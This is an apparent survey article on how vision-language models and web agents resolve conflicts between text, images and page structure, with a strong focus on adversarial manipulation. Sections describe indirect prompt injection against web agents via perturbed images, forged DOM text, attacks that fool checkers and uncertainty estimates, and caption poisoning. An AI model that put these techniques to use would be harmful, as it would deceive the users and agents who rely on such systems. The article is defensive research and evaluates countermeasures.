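The first rival rule ignores the weaker source completely, and its poor fit is evidence that the models blend the two. When the researchers damaged the inputs in other ways, by blacking out pixels and making the passages vaguer, the original weights predicted the models' preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones (R² differed by at most 0.021). In three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the weighting rule explained 76% to 87% of the variance.

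The rule has no term for conflict. With equal weights, text evidence of 5 and image evidence of −5 cancel out, and the model's preference is the same as if it had received neither source. People, by contrast, stop combining cues that are too far apart. When Barua and colleagues added a term that lets the weight on the text depend on how strongly the image contradicts it, R² rose by at most 0.001. A random forest, which can capture far more complicated patterns, did at most 0.015 better than the simple rule. However, the models had to choose between two answers, so they could not have rejected both.

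These preferences are calculated from probabilities, but users see written answers. When the models reasoned before picking an option, their choice matched the measured preference in 75% to 82% of the cases where they chose consistently.

### Why studies disagree about which channel wins

In 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text", and other researchers soon found models that favor images. The rule can account for both findings. On undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, for every model and every type of image. This is partly because the passage states its answer outright, while the model has to interpret the image. The models gave the intended answer in 92% to 96% of examples when they had only the passage, and in 69% to 91% when they had only the image.

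Qwen3.5-4B weighted text about 0.56 to 0.68 times as heavily as images. It leaned toward the image on scanned documents, where its text evidence was 1.44 times as strong as its image evidence, and toward the text on real-world scenes, where its text evidence was 2.88 times as strong. A model can therefore follow text most of the time while giving images more weight.

Text gave these models the clearer answer, so following it was often consistent with reliability weighting. But under this rule, evidence is strong when it pushes the model firmly toward an answer, whether or not the source is right. A clearly worded false caption therefore counts as strong evidence.

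It may be possible to locate integration bias inside a model. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models an image with a false caption, such as a dog captioned as a cat, and asked them to report the content of either the image or the caption. Nearly all the models were less accurate than when they had only the source they were asked about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse when asked about the caption, because they tended to report the image instead. On two sets of tiny images, Qwen2.5-VL tended to report the caption when asked about the image.

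Hua and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-VL's attention heads, which carry information from one part of the input to another. They multiplied the output of one head at a time by factors between −10 and 10. Amplifying some heads made the model report what the image showed more often, whichever source the question asked about, and amplifying others did the same for the caption. Other heads, which they call router heads, promoted the source the question asked about. Amplifying one router head improved accuracy for both sources on almost every dataset they tried.

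Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found heads with a similar effect in a counting task. They used only images whose objects the model could count correctly, then asked it to describe more objects than the image showed, such as four waterlilies when there were three. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count. With more objects, they followed the false number in the prompt up to 80% to 90% of the time. The models were less confident in their counts when there were more objects, so weaker image evidence may explain part of the change.

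Switching off three to ten attention heads cut agreement with the false number from 42–64% to 1–10% and hardly affected ordinary counting. The false number came from the user's own request, so some of the agreement may come from following the user rather than from relying on text as a source.

How models weigh text against images also depends on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) paired a picture of one arithmetic problem with the text of another, and charts with written reports that gave a different figure. They made either the image or the text progressively harder to read and measured how far the model's preference shifted toward the clean source. Degrading the text caused the larger shift in five of six open models on arithmetic, while degrading the image caused the larger shift in all six on charts.

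On the main arithmetic set, heavy damage to the text shifted Qwen2-VL-2B's preference by a median of 1.19 (in log-probability per token), while heavy damage to the image shifted it by 0.06. On charts, the shifts were 1.69 for the text and 2.96 for the image. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, behaved like the open models on charts, and GPT-5.6-Luna also did so on arithmetic.

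Under Barua and colleagues' rule, each shift is a weight multiplied by the evidence lost, so a large shift can come from a large weight or a large loss of evidence. The contrast remained when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much accuracy the model lost with the damaged source alone, which suggests that the weights differ. It also remained when they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables, so bars and axes did not cause it. But the arithmetic conflicts involve two unrelated problems, while a chart and its report answer the same question, and this difference could matter as much as the type of image. Weights measured on one task may therefore not hold on another.

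### Noticing a conflict

Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a single answer, so their experiment could not show whether a model had noticed the contradiction. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, let models answer freely and counted how often they mentioned the contradiction. They used 500 questions about images to create conflicts between two texts, between two images, and between a text and an image. The standard prompt did not hint that anything might be wrong.

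Models detected conflicts within one type of input 90% of the time, but the rate fell as low as 3% when text conflicted with an image. They detected conflicts between two images about as easily as conflicts between two texts, so poor image perception does not explain the gap. Telling the models to report any conflict raised the rates but did not close the gap.

The researchers traced the gap to attention, since text contributed more than images to the models' internal calculations. Artificially increasing attention to the weaker source improved conflict detection by 18%. The models in this study are now old, and GPT-4o was among the strongest.

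The best models of 2025 did far better on a similar task, though with more help from the prompt. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) pairs photographs of everyday scenes with captions altered in one detail, for example to call an orange object blue. People checked all 1,289 test cases. Each comes with a question about the altered detail and four options: the image's answer, the caption's answer, an unrelated answer, and "Conflicting information – cannot answer", which is the correct choice.

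| Model | Reported the conflict | Gave the image's answer | Gave the caption's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8% | 81.5% | 12.8% |

Most of the weaker models in the table simply answered from the image. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL caught more conflicts (7.1%) than the 30-billion-parameter version, so size alone did not help. Question format also mattered. When models could answer in their own words, GPT-4.1 Mini reported 39.9% of the conflicts and Qwen3-VL-30B reported 19.8%.

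Popordanoska and colleagues describe this as spontaneous detection, but their instructions tell the model to choose the conflict option if the image and the description contradict each other. The results therefore show how well a model can detect conflicts when it knows they are possible. An agent making a purchase usually has no such reminder. GPT-5's detection rate dropped to 68% on 271 conflicts about position, such as left and right.

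A model can also get a high detection rate by choosing the conflict option too readily. InstructBLIP, an older open model, reported 64% of conflicts but answered correctly only 43% of the time when the caption matched the image. InternVL 1.5 reported only 16% of conflicts but was correct on 93% of matching pairs. The results for matching pairs cover only open models, so they include no false alarm rate for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had high detection scores.

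Training can teach a model to detect conflicts with little loss of accuracy on matching pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B detected no conflicts before training and 77% after training on about 15,000 filtered examples, while its accuracy on matching pairs fell from 93% to 91%. Training on all 30,000 unfiltered examples raised detection only to 52%. The training and test conflicts came from the same procedure, so a model trained this way might do worse on other kinds of conflict.

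A model can also encode a conflict between two sources without using that information. Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their four models to tell matching image-caption pairs from conflicting ones. By the last layers, the classifiers were almost always right, but the models still gave worse answers when the sources conflicted. Many of the conflicts were crude, such as a car captioned as a horse, and subtler ones might be harder to detect in the activations.

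Conflicts in real listings often can't be detected by comparing a single pair of words. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) contains 14,690 questions built from online shopping material with inserted contradictions. Some questions only require a model to recognize a brand or read a price. Others require it to compare attributes, and the hardest require it to combine several clues with a rule or background knowledge, as when a luxury logo appears beside a suspiciously low price. The table shows the average task scores at each level for the two best of 13 models and for expert annotators.

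| Level | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 77% | 77% | 93% |
| Comparison of attributes | 85% | 79% | 95% |
| Reasoning about conflicts | 70% | 73% | 88% |

These averages fall only at the third level, although Tian and colleagues describe a steady decline from the first. A comparison of two closely related tasks supports their main point better. GPT-4.1 scored 98.1% on a task that required it to locate, recognize and read items on a listing, and 75.7% on one that also required it to apply a rule. Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy on rule-based questions only from 49.1% to 50.8%. A two-stage method, which marked the relevant parts of the image after a first attempt and then asked again, raised it to 53.5%.

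### Screenshots against the structural view

For agents, the most common pair of redundant channels is the screenshot and the structural view. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested which one models follow when the two conflict. In the simplest version, they replaced the text of one element in the structural view of a real web page with other text from the same page and left the screenshot unchanged. On one page, a highlighted control reads "Reservations" in the screenshot and "Budget Truck" in the structural view, and the model has to choose which text the control shows.

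Seven models, including GPT-5.4, read the screenshot correctly in 85% to 93% of 120 such cases when it was their only input. When they also received the altered structural view, they gave its false text in 41% to 79% of cases. To rule out misreading, Zhang and colleagues counted only the cases that a model had read correctly from the screenshot. The models still switched to the false text in 30% to 75% of these (51% for GPT-5.4). Two people given both inputs followed the structural view only 3% of the time.

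The researchers repeated the check with a close crop of the element instead of the whole screenshot. The four open models were 91% to 93% accurate on the crop but switched at nearly the same rate as before, so reading the pixels was not the main problem. Most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors came from copying a single string. When the researchers blanked out that conflicting text inside the model, 63% of its wrong answers reverted to what the screenshot showed, compared with 3% when they blanked out the same amount of other text.

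The models also used the structural view when the screenshot was unclear. In a reversed test, the researchers blurred the element in the screenshot and left the structural view correct. With the blurred image alone, the two models' accuracy was 54% and 59%. Adding the structural view raised it to 95% and 100%. Relying on the structural view is sensible when the image is bad, but models that also defer to it when the image is clear are giving it too much weight.

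Edited pages might not resemble the pages agents meet in practice, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for conflicts on 38 live websites. A crawler compared each page's structural view with its screenshot and found 225 elements whose text differed between the two, of which 182 remained after an audit. In most of these, the structural view had a hidden label or tooltip that differed from the visible text. Four open models followed these labels and tooltips at most 8% of the time.

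In the remaining 42 cases, from 11 sites, a ticker, clock or counter had changed between the capture of the structural view and the screenshot. The models gave the stale value much more often in these cases.

| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone (all 182 cases) | Followed a hidden label or tooltip | Followed a stale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94% | 2–3% | 38% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 96% | 2–8% | 45% |
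| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96% | 1–2% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 95% | 2–5% | 88% |

The models evidently copy text from the structural view selectively, when it looks like another reading of the value they are looking for. This is also when the two channels should match. With only 42 stale cases, the exact percentages are uncertain, but even for the least affected model, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 25%.

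Results were similar on phone screens. In 114 cases, the structural view listed an element that two people agreed was not on the screen. Three of the four open models reported it as visible in 75% to 99% of cases. Qwen3-VL-30B did so in only 19%, although it was one of the worst on stale values.

Zhang and colleagues always count the screenshot as correct. That is right for the stale values, because the agent captured the screenshot after the text. If it had captured the text last, always preferring the screenshot would mean using the outdated value.

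### Acting on a conflict

In these tests, a wrong reading usually led to a wrong action. Zhang and colleagues had three open models click on a named element in a browser or on an Android phone. When the structural view assigned that name to a different element, the models clicked on the wrong item in 91% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 5% when the channels agreed.

The researchers also ran browser tasks of up to six clicks in which the channels conflicted only at the first step. After a wrong first click, every later screenshot and structural view was accurate, so the agent could have seen its mistake and gone back. It recovered in 41% to 63% of tasks that needed a single click, but in at most 3% of those that needed two or more.

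How an agent expresses its action affects which channel it relies on. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the false text in 11% of cases when it had to give screen coordinates, in 90% when it had to give the element's number in a list, and in 98% when it had to give the element's text. However, when giving coordinates, the model missed the target 43% of the time even without a conflict. It also clicked on the location of invisible elements that existed only in the structural view in 84% of cases.

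Changing a model's reading of a screenshot is easier than changing its actions. When told in the prompt that the screenshot was the authoritative source, GPT-5.4 switched to the false text in 5% of the cases it had read correctly, down from 51%. Zhang and colleagues then tried a similar instruction on four open models that had to click on an element by its number. They compared it with two defenses that, before each click, crop the proposed element out of the screenshot and check whether it shows the intended target. If it does not, one defense refuses to click, and the other searches the screen for an element that does.

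| Defense | Clicked on the item with the false text | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% |
| Refuse if the pixels do not match | 22–38% | 96–100% |
| Search for an element that matches | 28–43% | 56–75% |

The instruction made almost no difference. The action format is a likely reason, since a model that has to answer with a number from the list must go back to the altered text to find one, but these were also different models from the ones that had responded well to the instruction. Refusing prevented most of the wrong clicks but didn't complete any more tasks. Searching for a match prevented about as many wrong clicks and completed some more tasks, but took about two extra model queries per action. On crowded phone screens, it took three to six extra queries and repaired fewer errors.

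These defenses all leave the model unchanged. Another option is to train the agent to stop when text and image conflict. The search also takes each element's position from the structural view, so it offers no protection if those positions are false.

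## The case for weighting each channel by its reliability

A rule such as "always trust the screenshot" works only when the screenshot is the more reliable channel. Screenshots and the structural view mostly fail on different pages, so a system that can estimate which channel is failing should make fewer mistakes than one that always relies on the same channel.

Suppose two channels each give the wrong price on 10% of pages, independently. Both are right on 81% of pages, only one on 18%, and neither on 1%. An agent that always uses the same channel gets the right price on 90% of pages. If it instead estimates which channel to believe, and chooses correctly on a fraction *q* of the pages where only one is right, it gets the right price on 81% + 18% × *q* of pages. That exceeds 90% whenever *q* is above one half, so any estimate better than chance improves accuracy.

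The estimate has to be much more accurate if one channel is more reliable than the other. With error rates of 5% and 20%, always using the better channel gives the right price on 95% of pages. Exactly one channel is right on 23% of pages, and the better channel is the right one on 19% of all pages. An estimator therefore has to choose correctly in about 83% of the cases where only one channel is right to match always using the better channel.

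### From uncertainty to weights

Some systems infer reliability from a known condition. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pedestrian detector that adjusts the weights of its color and infrared cameras based on scene brightness. Such rules cover only the failures their designers anticipated, so most recent methods estimate each channel's uncertainty from the input itself.

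The simplest measure uses a classifier's output probabilities. If the probability is spread evenly over several colors for the kettle, the prediction is uncertain, but a classifier can also assign high probability to the wrong color. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. A third encodes each input as a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point and uses the variance to estimate noise. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) points out that methods of this kind have no correct uncertainty values to train on, so they learn uncertainty from indirect signals, which may not reflect how often the predictions are right.

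The next step is to turn uncertainties into weights, and similar-looking formulas can give very different results. *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (2026) makes each weight proportional to one divided by the channel's uncertainty, and trains that uncertainty to match the channel's actual prediction error. *URMF* (2026), a sarcasm detector for posts with text and images, uses the exponential of one divided by the variance. For variances of 0.1 and 0.2, the human weighting rule gives the better channel a weight of 0.67, while the exponential version gives it 0.99. This leaves almost no weight for the noisier channel, which is harmful if the variance estimates are wrong.

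Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* that a model can assign a low variance, σ², to a corrupted input. They therefore use a small network to predict a second number, *r*, between 0 and 1, for each channel, and weight the channel in proportion to *r*/σ² instead of 1/σ². If one channel has a variance of 1 and the other 4, the first normally gets four times the weight, but the weights are equal if the first channel's *r* is a quarter of the second's. However, only the ratio *r*/σ² affects the result, so training on the task cannot separate the two numbers, and *r* is not a calibrated measure of quality.

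### Belief and doubt

Evidential methods give each channel an explicit way to express that it has little information. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, introduced the version on which many later methods build. For each channel, a network outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ, zero or more, for each of *K* possible answers. The method converts these amounts into a belief *b*ₖ in each answer and an overall doubt *u*:

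*b*ₖ = *e*ₖ / *S* and *u* = *K* / *S*, where *S* = *e*₁ + … + *e*_K + *K*

The beliefs and the doubt add up to 1. With no evidence, all the beliefs are zero and the doubt is 1. If a second channel has beliefs *b*′ₖ and doubt *u*′, Dempster's rule of combination gives

combined belief in *k* = (*b*ₖ*b*′ₖ + *b*ₖ*u*′ + *b*′ₖ*u*) / (1 − *C*)

combined doubt = *uu*′ / (1 − *C*)

Here *C* measures conflict. It is the sum of the products *b*ᵢ*b*′ⱼ over all pairs of different answers.

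Suppose the kettle is either blue or red. The description provides 8 units of evidence for blue and none for red, which gives a belief in blue of 0.8 and a doubt of 0.2. A blurry photo provides 2 units for red and none for blue, which gives a belief in red of 0.5 and a doubt of 0.5. The conflict *C* between them is 0.4. Combining the two by reliability favors the description, the clearer channel, and gives a belief of 0.67 in blue and 0.17 in red, with a doubt of 0.17.

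If the photo is sharp and provides 8 units for red, the combined belief is 0.44 for each color. The combined doubt is only 0.11, lower than the 0.2 for each channel alone. Dividing by 1 − *C* discards the conflict and rescales what is left. The equal beliefs leave the color undecided, but the doubt figure does not reflect the contradiction between two clear sources. An agent that used this figure to decide when to ask the user would be least likely to ask when clear sources conflict, which is when it most needs to.

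The doubts of two channels also may not be comparable. Evidence of 4 for blue and 1 for red gives a doubt of 0.29, while evidence of 40 and 10 gives 0.04, although both favor blue by four to one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, found that changing the depth of one channel's network was enough to change its evidence and doubt for the same input. A channel can therefore dominate because of its network's design. They instead use a router, a separate network that sees all the channels together and sets the weights. In tests on six datasets, it was on average 0.91 percentage points more accurate than the best method that relied on each channel's own uncertainty, even after recalibration.

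*Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) criticizes another assumption, that each channel holds enough information to identify a single answer. A photo of a kettle may narrow it down to three similar models, and only the text can identify which one it is. Training the image network to pick one kettle anyway makes it overconfident.

### What the weights gain under noise

Wei and colleagues add a known amount of noise to an input and train a small network to predict that amount. They also measure how much the model depends on each channel by removing the channel and recording how much the output changes. A channel's weight is proportional to 1/(ρα), where ρ is the square of the estimated noise level and α is the dependence.

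The correction for dependence addresses a model's bias toward one channel, which can make adaptive weights worse than fixed ones. In a task with sound and video, the model relied on sound four times as much as on video because sound was easier to learn from. When the video was noisy, ordinary uncertainty weighting further reduced the video's already smaller influence.

The table gives accuracy in judging the sentiment of posts with text and an image when Gaussian noise affects half of the data. Late fusion combines separate text and image predictions in a fixed way. MMBT is a transformer that processes text and image together without explicit reliability weights.

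| Method | No noise | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 76.9% | 63.5% | 55.2% |
| MMBT | 78.5% | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Han and colleagues | 74.9% | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Wei and colleagues | 80.8% | 77.9% | 63.6% |

At moderate noise, the gain is 14 points over late fusion and 6 over MMBT, which is the fairer comparison. The evidential method is worse than MMBT at moderate noise and better only when the noise is heavy. The noise estimator also worked on salt noise, which corrupts scattered pixels and was not in its training data. Accuracy with moderate salt noise was 78.3%.

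Estimators that aren't trained on noise are less dependable. Palo and colleagues' system diagnoses an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and laboratory values. As they replaced the laboratory values with random numbers, *r* for that channel fell from 0.37 to 0.11, as it should. For the ECG, *r* fell from 0.45 to 0.36 under moderate noise but rose to 0.51 under severe noise, when the system's predictions were at their worst. The ECG's effective precision was then almost twice as high as with a clean signal, even though the noise wasn't designed to mislead the system.

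### Adjusting a vision-language model

The methods so far assume that each channel has a separate network and that the outputs are combined at some point. A vision-language model has no such point, since text and image information mix throughout the network. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) describes a way to change the balance between channels by editing the model's activations. The researchers ask the model the same question twice, once with an instruction to answer from the image and once with an instruction to answer from the text. They subtract one set of activations from the other and average the difference over many questions to get a direction that represents a preference for one channel. Adding a scaled copy of this direction at a chosen layer, at every step of the answer, pushes the model toward that channel.

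Steering controls the preference but does not measure reliability. With a constant scale, it imposes another fixed preference. To adapt it to each page, a developer would need something like Wei and colleagues' estimator to set the direction and strength.

### A clear forgery earns a high weight

The main objection to reliability weighting is that reliability estimates measure noise, not honesty. In the kettle example, the description outweighed the photo because the description was clear and the photo was blurry. The calculation would be the same if a seller had lied in the description and uploaded a blurry photo of a red kettle.

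Weighting by reliability gives an attacker two ways to gain influence: make the forged channel clearer or the genuine one less clear. The second requires no false content in the genuine channel. Suppose a genuine and a forged reading have equal variance, so the weighted estimate lies halfway between them. If the attacker triples the standard deviation of the genuine reading, its variance becomes nine times as large, and the forged reading's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

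Current vision-language models respond in a similar way. When Barua and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B scanned documents with contradictory text, a mild blur of 2 pixels in radius was enough to switch the model's average preference from the image's answer to the text's. This switch makes sense if the blur is accidental, because fine print is hard to read through it, but an attacker can also blur an image deliberately to make the model favor the text.

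An attacker who can calculate how the model will react can also target the uncertainty estimate directly. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which lower the estimated uncertainty, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it. An attacker could use an overconfidence attack on the forged channel to make a fusion system give it more weight, or an underconfidence attack on the honest channel to reduce its weight. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) showed that small changes to an input can badly distort a model's confidence while leaving its predictions unchanged, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack.

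Attacks can defeat the certainty estimate even when they don't target it. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four networks from the family that evidential fusion uses. Their attacks aimed only to change the predicted class, yet the estimated certainty mostly stayed about the same. In one example, altering a picture of a frog changed the prediction to "deer" or "bird" with similar or higher certainty.

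In *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in fusion. They altered one randomly chosen channel of each input and tested ECML, a 2024 evidential method designed for conflicting channels. Its accuracy dropped sharply, but its estimated uncertainty fell below the level for clean inputs. For the weighting rule to work, uncertainty would have had to rise.

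### Withstanding one corrupted channel

One reply is to train the fusion system on attacks. Wang and colleagues train an evidence network on both clean and attacked inputs. A second stage uses that network to sort each channel's features into those that look trustworthy and those that look altered. It repairs some of the altered features, reduces the influence of the rest, and combines the channels with Dempster's rule. The table shows accuracy on photos of faces and scenes, where the channels are different sets of features from the same photo.

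| Method | Faces, clean | Faces, one channel attacked | Scenes, clean | Scenes, one channel attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 92% | 18% | 68% | 18% |
| ECML | 94% | 42% | 73% | 7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 98% | 89% | 74% | 49% |

The improvement is large, but the defense was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, which made only small numerical changes to a channel. A seller who writes "blue" instead of "red" is not limited to such changes. The defense also assumes that an attacker usually reaches only one channel, although the system's uncertainty did rise when Wang and colleagues attacked more than one.

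Earlier work made the same assumption. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) trained models to limit the damage from corruption in any one source, but left deliberate attacks on deep networks to later research. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) studied such attacks, using tasks with three channels. Standard models failed when an attacker altered any one channel. A fusion method that used the consistency among channels was more robust and lost no accuracy on clean inputs.

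If three independent channels give prices of $49, $49 and $19, the median is $49, and an attacker who controls only one channel cannot move the median outside the range of the other two. If there are only two channels and they give $49 and $19, checking them for consistency cannot show which price is false. Many agents have only two channels, or have three that are not independent because they all come from the same HTML.

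Training against attacks can also backfire. Wang and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, to an improved version of Han and colleagues' method. Accuracy under attack rose from 14% to 43% on scenes but fell from 40% to 1% on faces. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) reports similar problems in models that combine a camera with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Training against attacks on one sensor often made the model less robust to attacks on that same sensor. The study also examines how this training affects robustness to attacks on the other sensor. Training against attacks on both sensors together modestly helped some models.

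A developer who hardens one channel therefore has to test all of them again. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, still lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

### Certified bounds

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. *MMCert* (2024) was the first for models with several channels. It randomly selects a small part of each channel, such as a few words and a few patches of the image, and runs the model on that selection. It repeats this many times with different selections and returns the most common answer.

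The guarantee holds because most selections miss the altered parts. Suppose each selection keeps 5 of 50 words and 10 of 100 image patches, and an attacker changes one word and two patches. A selection misses the changed word with probability 0.9 and both changed patches with probability 0.81, so it misses all three with probability 0.73. The attack can therefore change at most 27% of the votes. If the correct answer had 80% of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 53% and still wins.

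Unlike the single-source defenses, this argument allows the attacker to alter both channels, but it limits how much of each can change. If the attacker rewrites the whole description, every selection of words contains altered text and the guarantee no longer holds.

The method also works only if the answer stays the same when most of the input is removed. *MMCert* outperformed an earlier certified defense on road segmentation and emotion recognition, where the evidence is spread over many pixels or frames. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) applied the same kind of random selection to about 100 hateful memes that a safety model had correctly flagged, and could not certify any of them. A meme's meaning often depends on particular words together with a particular image, and a random selection rarely keeps both. A shop page has the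 same problem, since the price may be a single word, which a random selection of 10% of the words would miss nine times out of ten.

### Learning from past errors

The remaining reply is to base reliability on a record of past errors instead of the appearance of the current input. Then making a forgery clearer would not raise its weight. The experiment with the robotic handle showed that people can learn from such a record, though they still trusted the machine too much. The deception detector that trains each channel's uncertainty to match its actual errors applies the same idea.

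In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' router, the average weight given to each component network had a correlation of 0.78 with that network's accuracy, so the router had learned which networks were generally good. Across individual inputs, the correlation between a network's weight and whether it was right was only 0.18. Part of the gap is unavoidable because a single answer is either right or wrong. Still, the case for adaptive weighting depends on identifying which network is failing on a given input, and the router was much worse at this than at ranking networks overall.

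The system should also keep a separate reliability record for each shop. Accessibility trees may be accurate on nearly all websites, so a single record for all of them would lead the agent to trust a forged label too much. Separate records avoid this, even when a shop controls several channels, because the agent can discount that shop's text and photos alike.

Keeping a record for each shop still helps only if past honesty predicts future honesty. After 100 accurate listings and no false ones, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives a 101/102 chance, or about 99%, that the next listing is accurate. A seller can earn that score with honest listings for 100 cheap items and then lie about an expensive one. A new shop has no record. The agent must also be able to tell which shop, reviewer or advertiser supplied each part of the page.

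## The case for an alarm when image and text disagree

An agent has to estimate how reliable each channel is before it can weight them, but to raise an alarm it only has to notice that two channels cannot both be right. It can then stop, look more closely or ask the user.

An alarm could help because an attacker can't change everything the agent relies on. Suppose a seller alters a product photo so that the agent's captioning model describes a red kettle as blue. Other models may still describe it as red, which conflicts with the false caption. This conflict doesn't depend on how the seller altered the photo, so a consistency check could catch new attacks that a filter trained on known ones might miss.

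Comparing channels to detect an attack only works if the attacker has left at least one of them alone. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* argues that several channels rarely fail at once, particularly when they come from separate physical sensors. Its defense includes a small network that compares three channels and estimates the probability that each one was altered, as well as the probability that none was. The system then relies mainly on the channels that agree. Robustness improved by 19.7% to 48.2% in object detection, but by only 1.6% to 6.7% in sentiment analysis, the only one of the three tasks that included text.

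A check that compares only two channels cannot show which one to drop when they disagree. It also cannot detect an aligned injection, which presents the same false content in several channels, because those channels do not conflict.

Each of the main checks compares either two descriptions of an image, two versions of the image, or the model's predictions with and without each channel. Most come from research on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a harmful answer out of a model. But the user is the victim in indirect prompt injection, so jailbreak results may not carry over to agents.

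### Describing the image again

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested a check on a web agent. They wrote 200 attack tasks for a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and a separate captioning model described the images on each page. The attacker was an ordinary seller or poster who could change one image by amounts too small to notice.

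The captioning model's weights were public, so the attacker could calculate which pixel changes would make it write a chosen caption. The attacker's text appeared in 92% of the captions, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of the tasks.

To check its captions, the agent sends each image on the page to GPT-4o separately and asks for a new caption. If the new caption conflicts with the one it already has, the agent replaces the old caption with the new one. This reduced the success of the captioner attack to nearly zero. The check corrects the caption without raising an alarm, but the same comparison could trigger either response.

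Wu and colleagues tested two prompts that asked GPT-4o to watch for conflicts between text and image during its normal work. One told it to give priority to the image when the two were inconsistent, and the other told it to stop immediately. Neither made the agent more robust. Comparing text and image helped only as a separate step, which fits how rarely models of that period mentioned conflicts unless specifically asked.

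The separate step adds a lot of computation, because it needs at least one extra model call per image and 70% of the pages had more than ten images. An attacker can also target the checker. Pixel changes designed to fool public image-text models also worked on GPT-4o, and 38% of its own captions then contained the attacker's text. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate that an attack on the checked agent would succeed at most 38% of the time.

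That bound is higher than the 31% for the agent with no defense, so it does not guarantee any improvement against an attacker who switches targets. The real rate would probably be lower. An agent that used GPT-4o's own captions carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks under this attack. GPT-4o is now an old model and these rates are out of date, but an attacker can still target any checker that reads the attacker's image.

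Wu and colleagues found the same problem with an evaluator, a component that reviews the agent's finished attempt and can request another. With a clean caption, the evaluator reduced attack success from 31% to 25%. When it received the false caption too, attack success rose to 36%, because it approved more of the attacker's actions and sometimes rejected correct ones.

One response is to use a different model as the checker. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an agent in which one vision-language model finds items on the screen and a second, typically from another vendor, checks the result. An attack optimized against the first model is less likely to fool both. The second model can examine the screenshot or compare the proposed click with the DOM, for example to see whether the click would land on an advertisement. But an attacker who controls certain ad banners can rewrite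 the DOM and get past the DOM check.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) applies a similar comparison to training data, where an attacker may have planted image-caption pairs that teach a model to misbehave later. The method predicts a representation of each image's caption and measures how far the actual caption is from it. Pairs that match closely count as clean, clear mismatches count as poisoned, and uncertain pairs go to a second stage. An agent could use the same rule to make extra model calls only in unclear cases.

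### Regenerating or denoising the image

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect images that have been altered to mislead a model. The model describes the image, and an image generator draws a new picture from that description. Image encoders then convert both pictures into lists of numbers representing their content, and the system flags the original if the two lists are too dissimilar. Suppose an altered photo of a red kettle makes the model describe a dog. The new picture would show a dog, which looks nothing like the photo.

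Using a second image made detection more accurate. In tests where half the images were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, comparing the caption directly with the image was right 51% to 62% of the time. MirrorCheck's accuracy ranged from 67% for the model MiniGPT-4 to 99% for BLIP-2. In one setup, the average similarity for BLIP-2 was 0.70 for clean images and 0.44 for altered ones. For MiniGPT-4, the averages were 0.61 and 0.52, which leaves much less room for a cut-off between them.

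The full process took about 15 seconds per image. Fares and colleagues cut this to 1.2 seconds by generating a rougher picture, with a small loss in detection.

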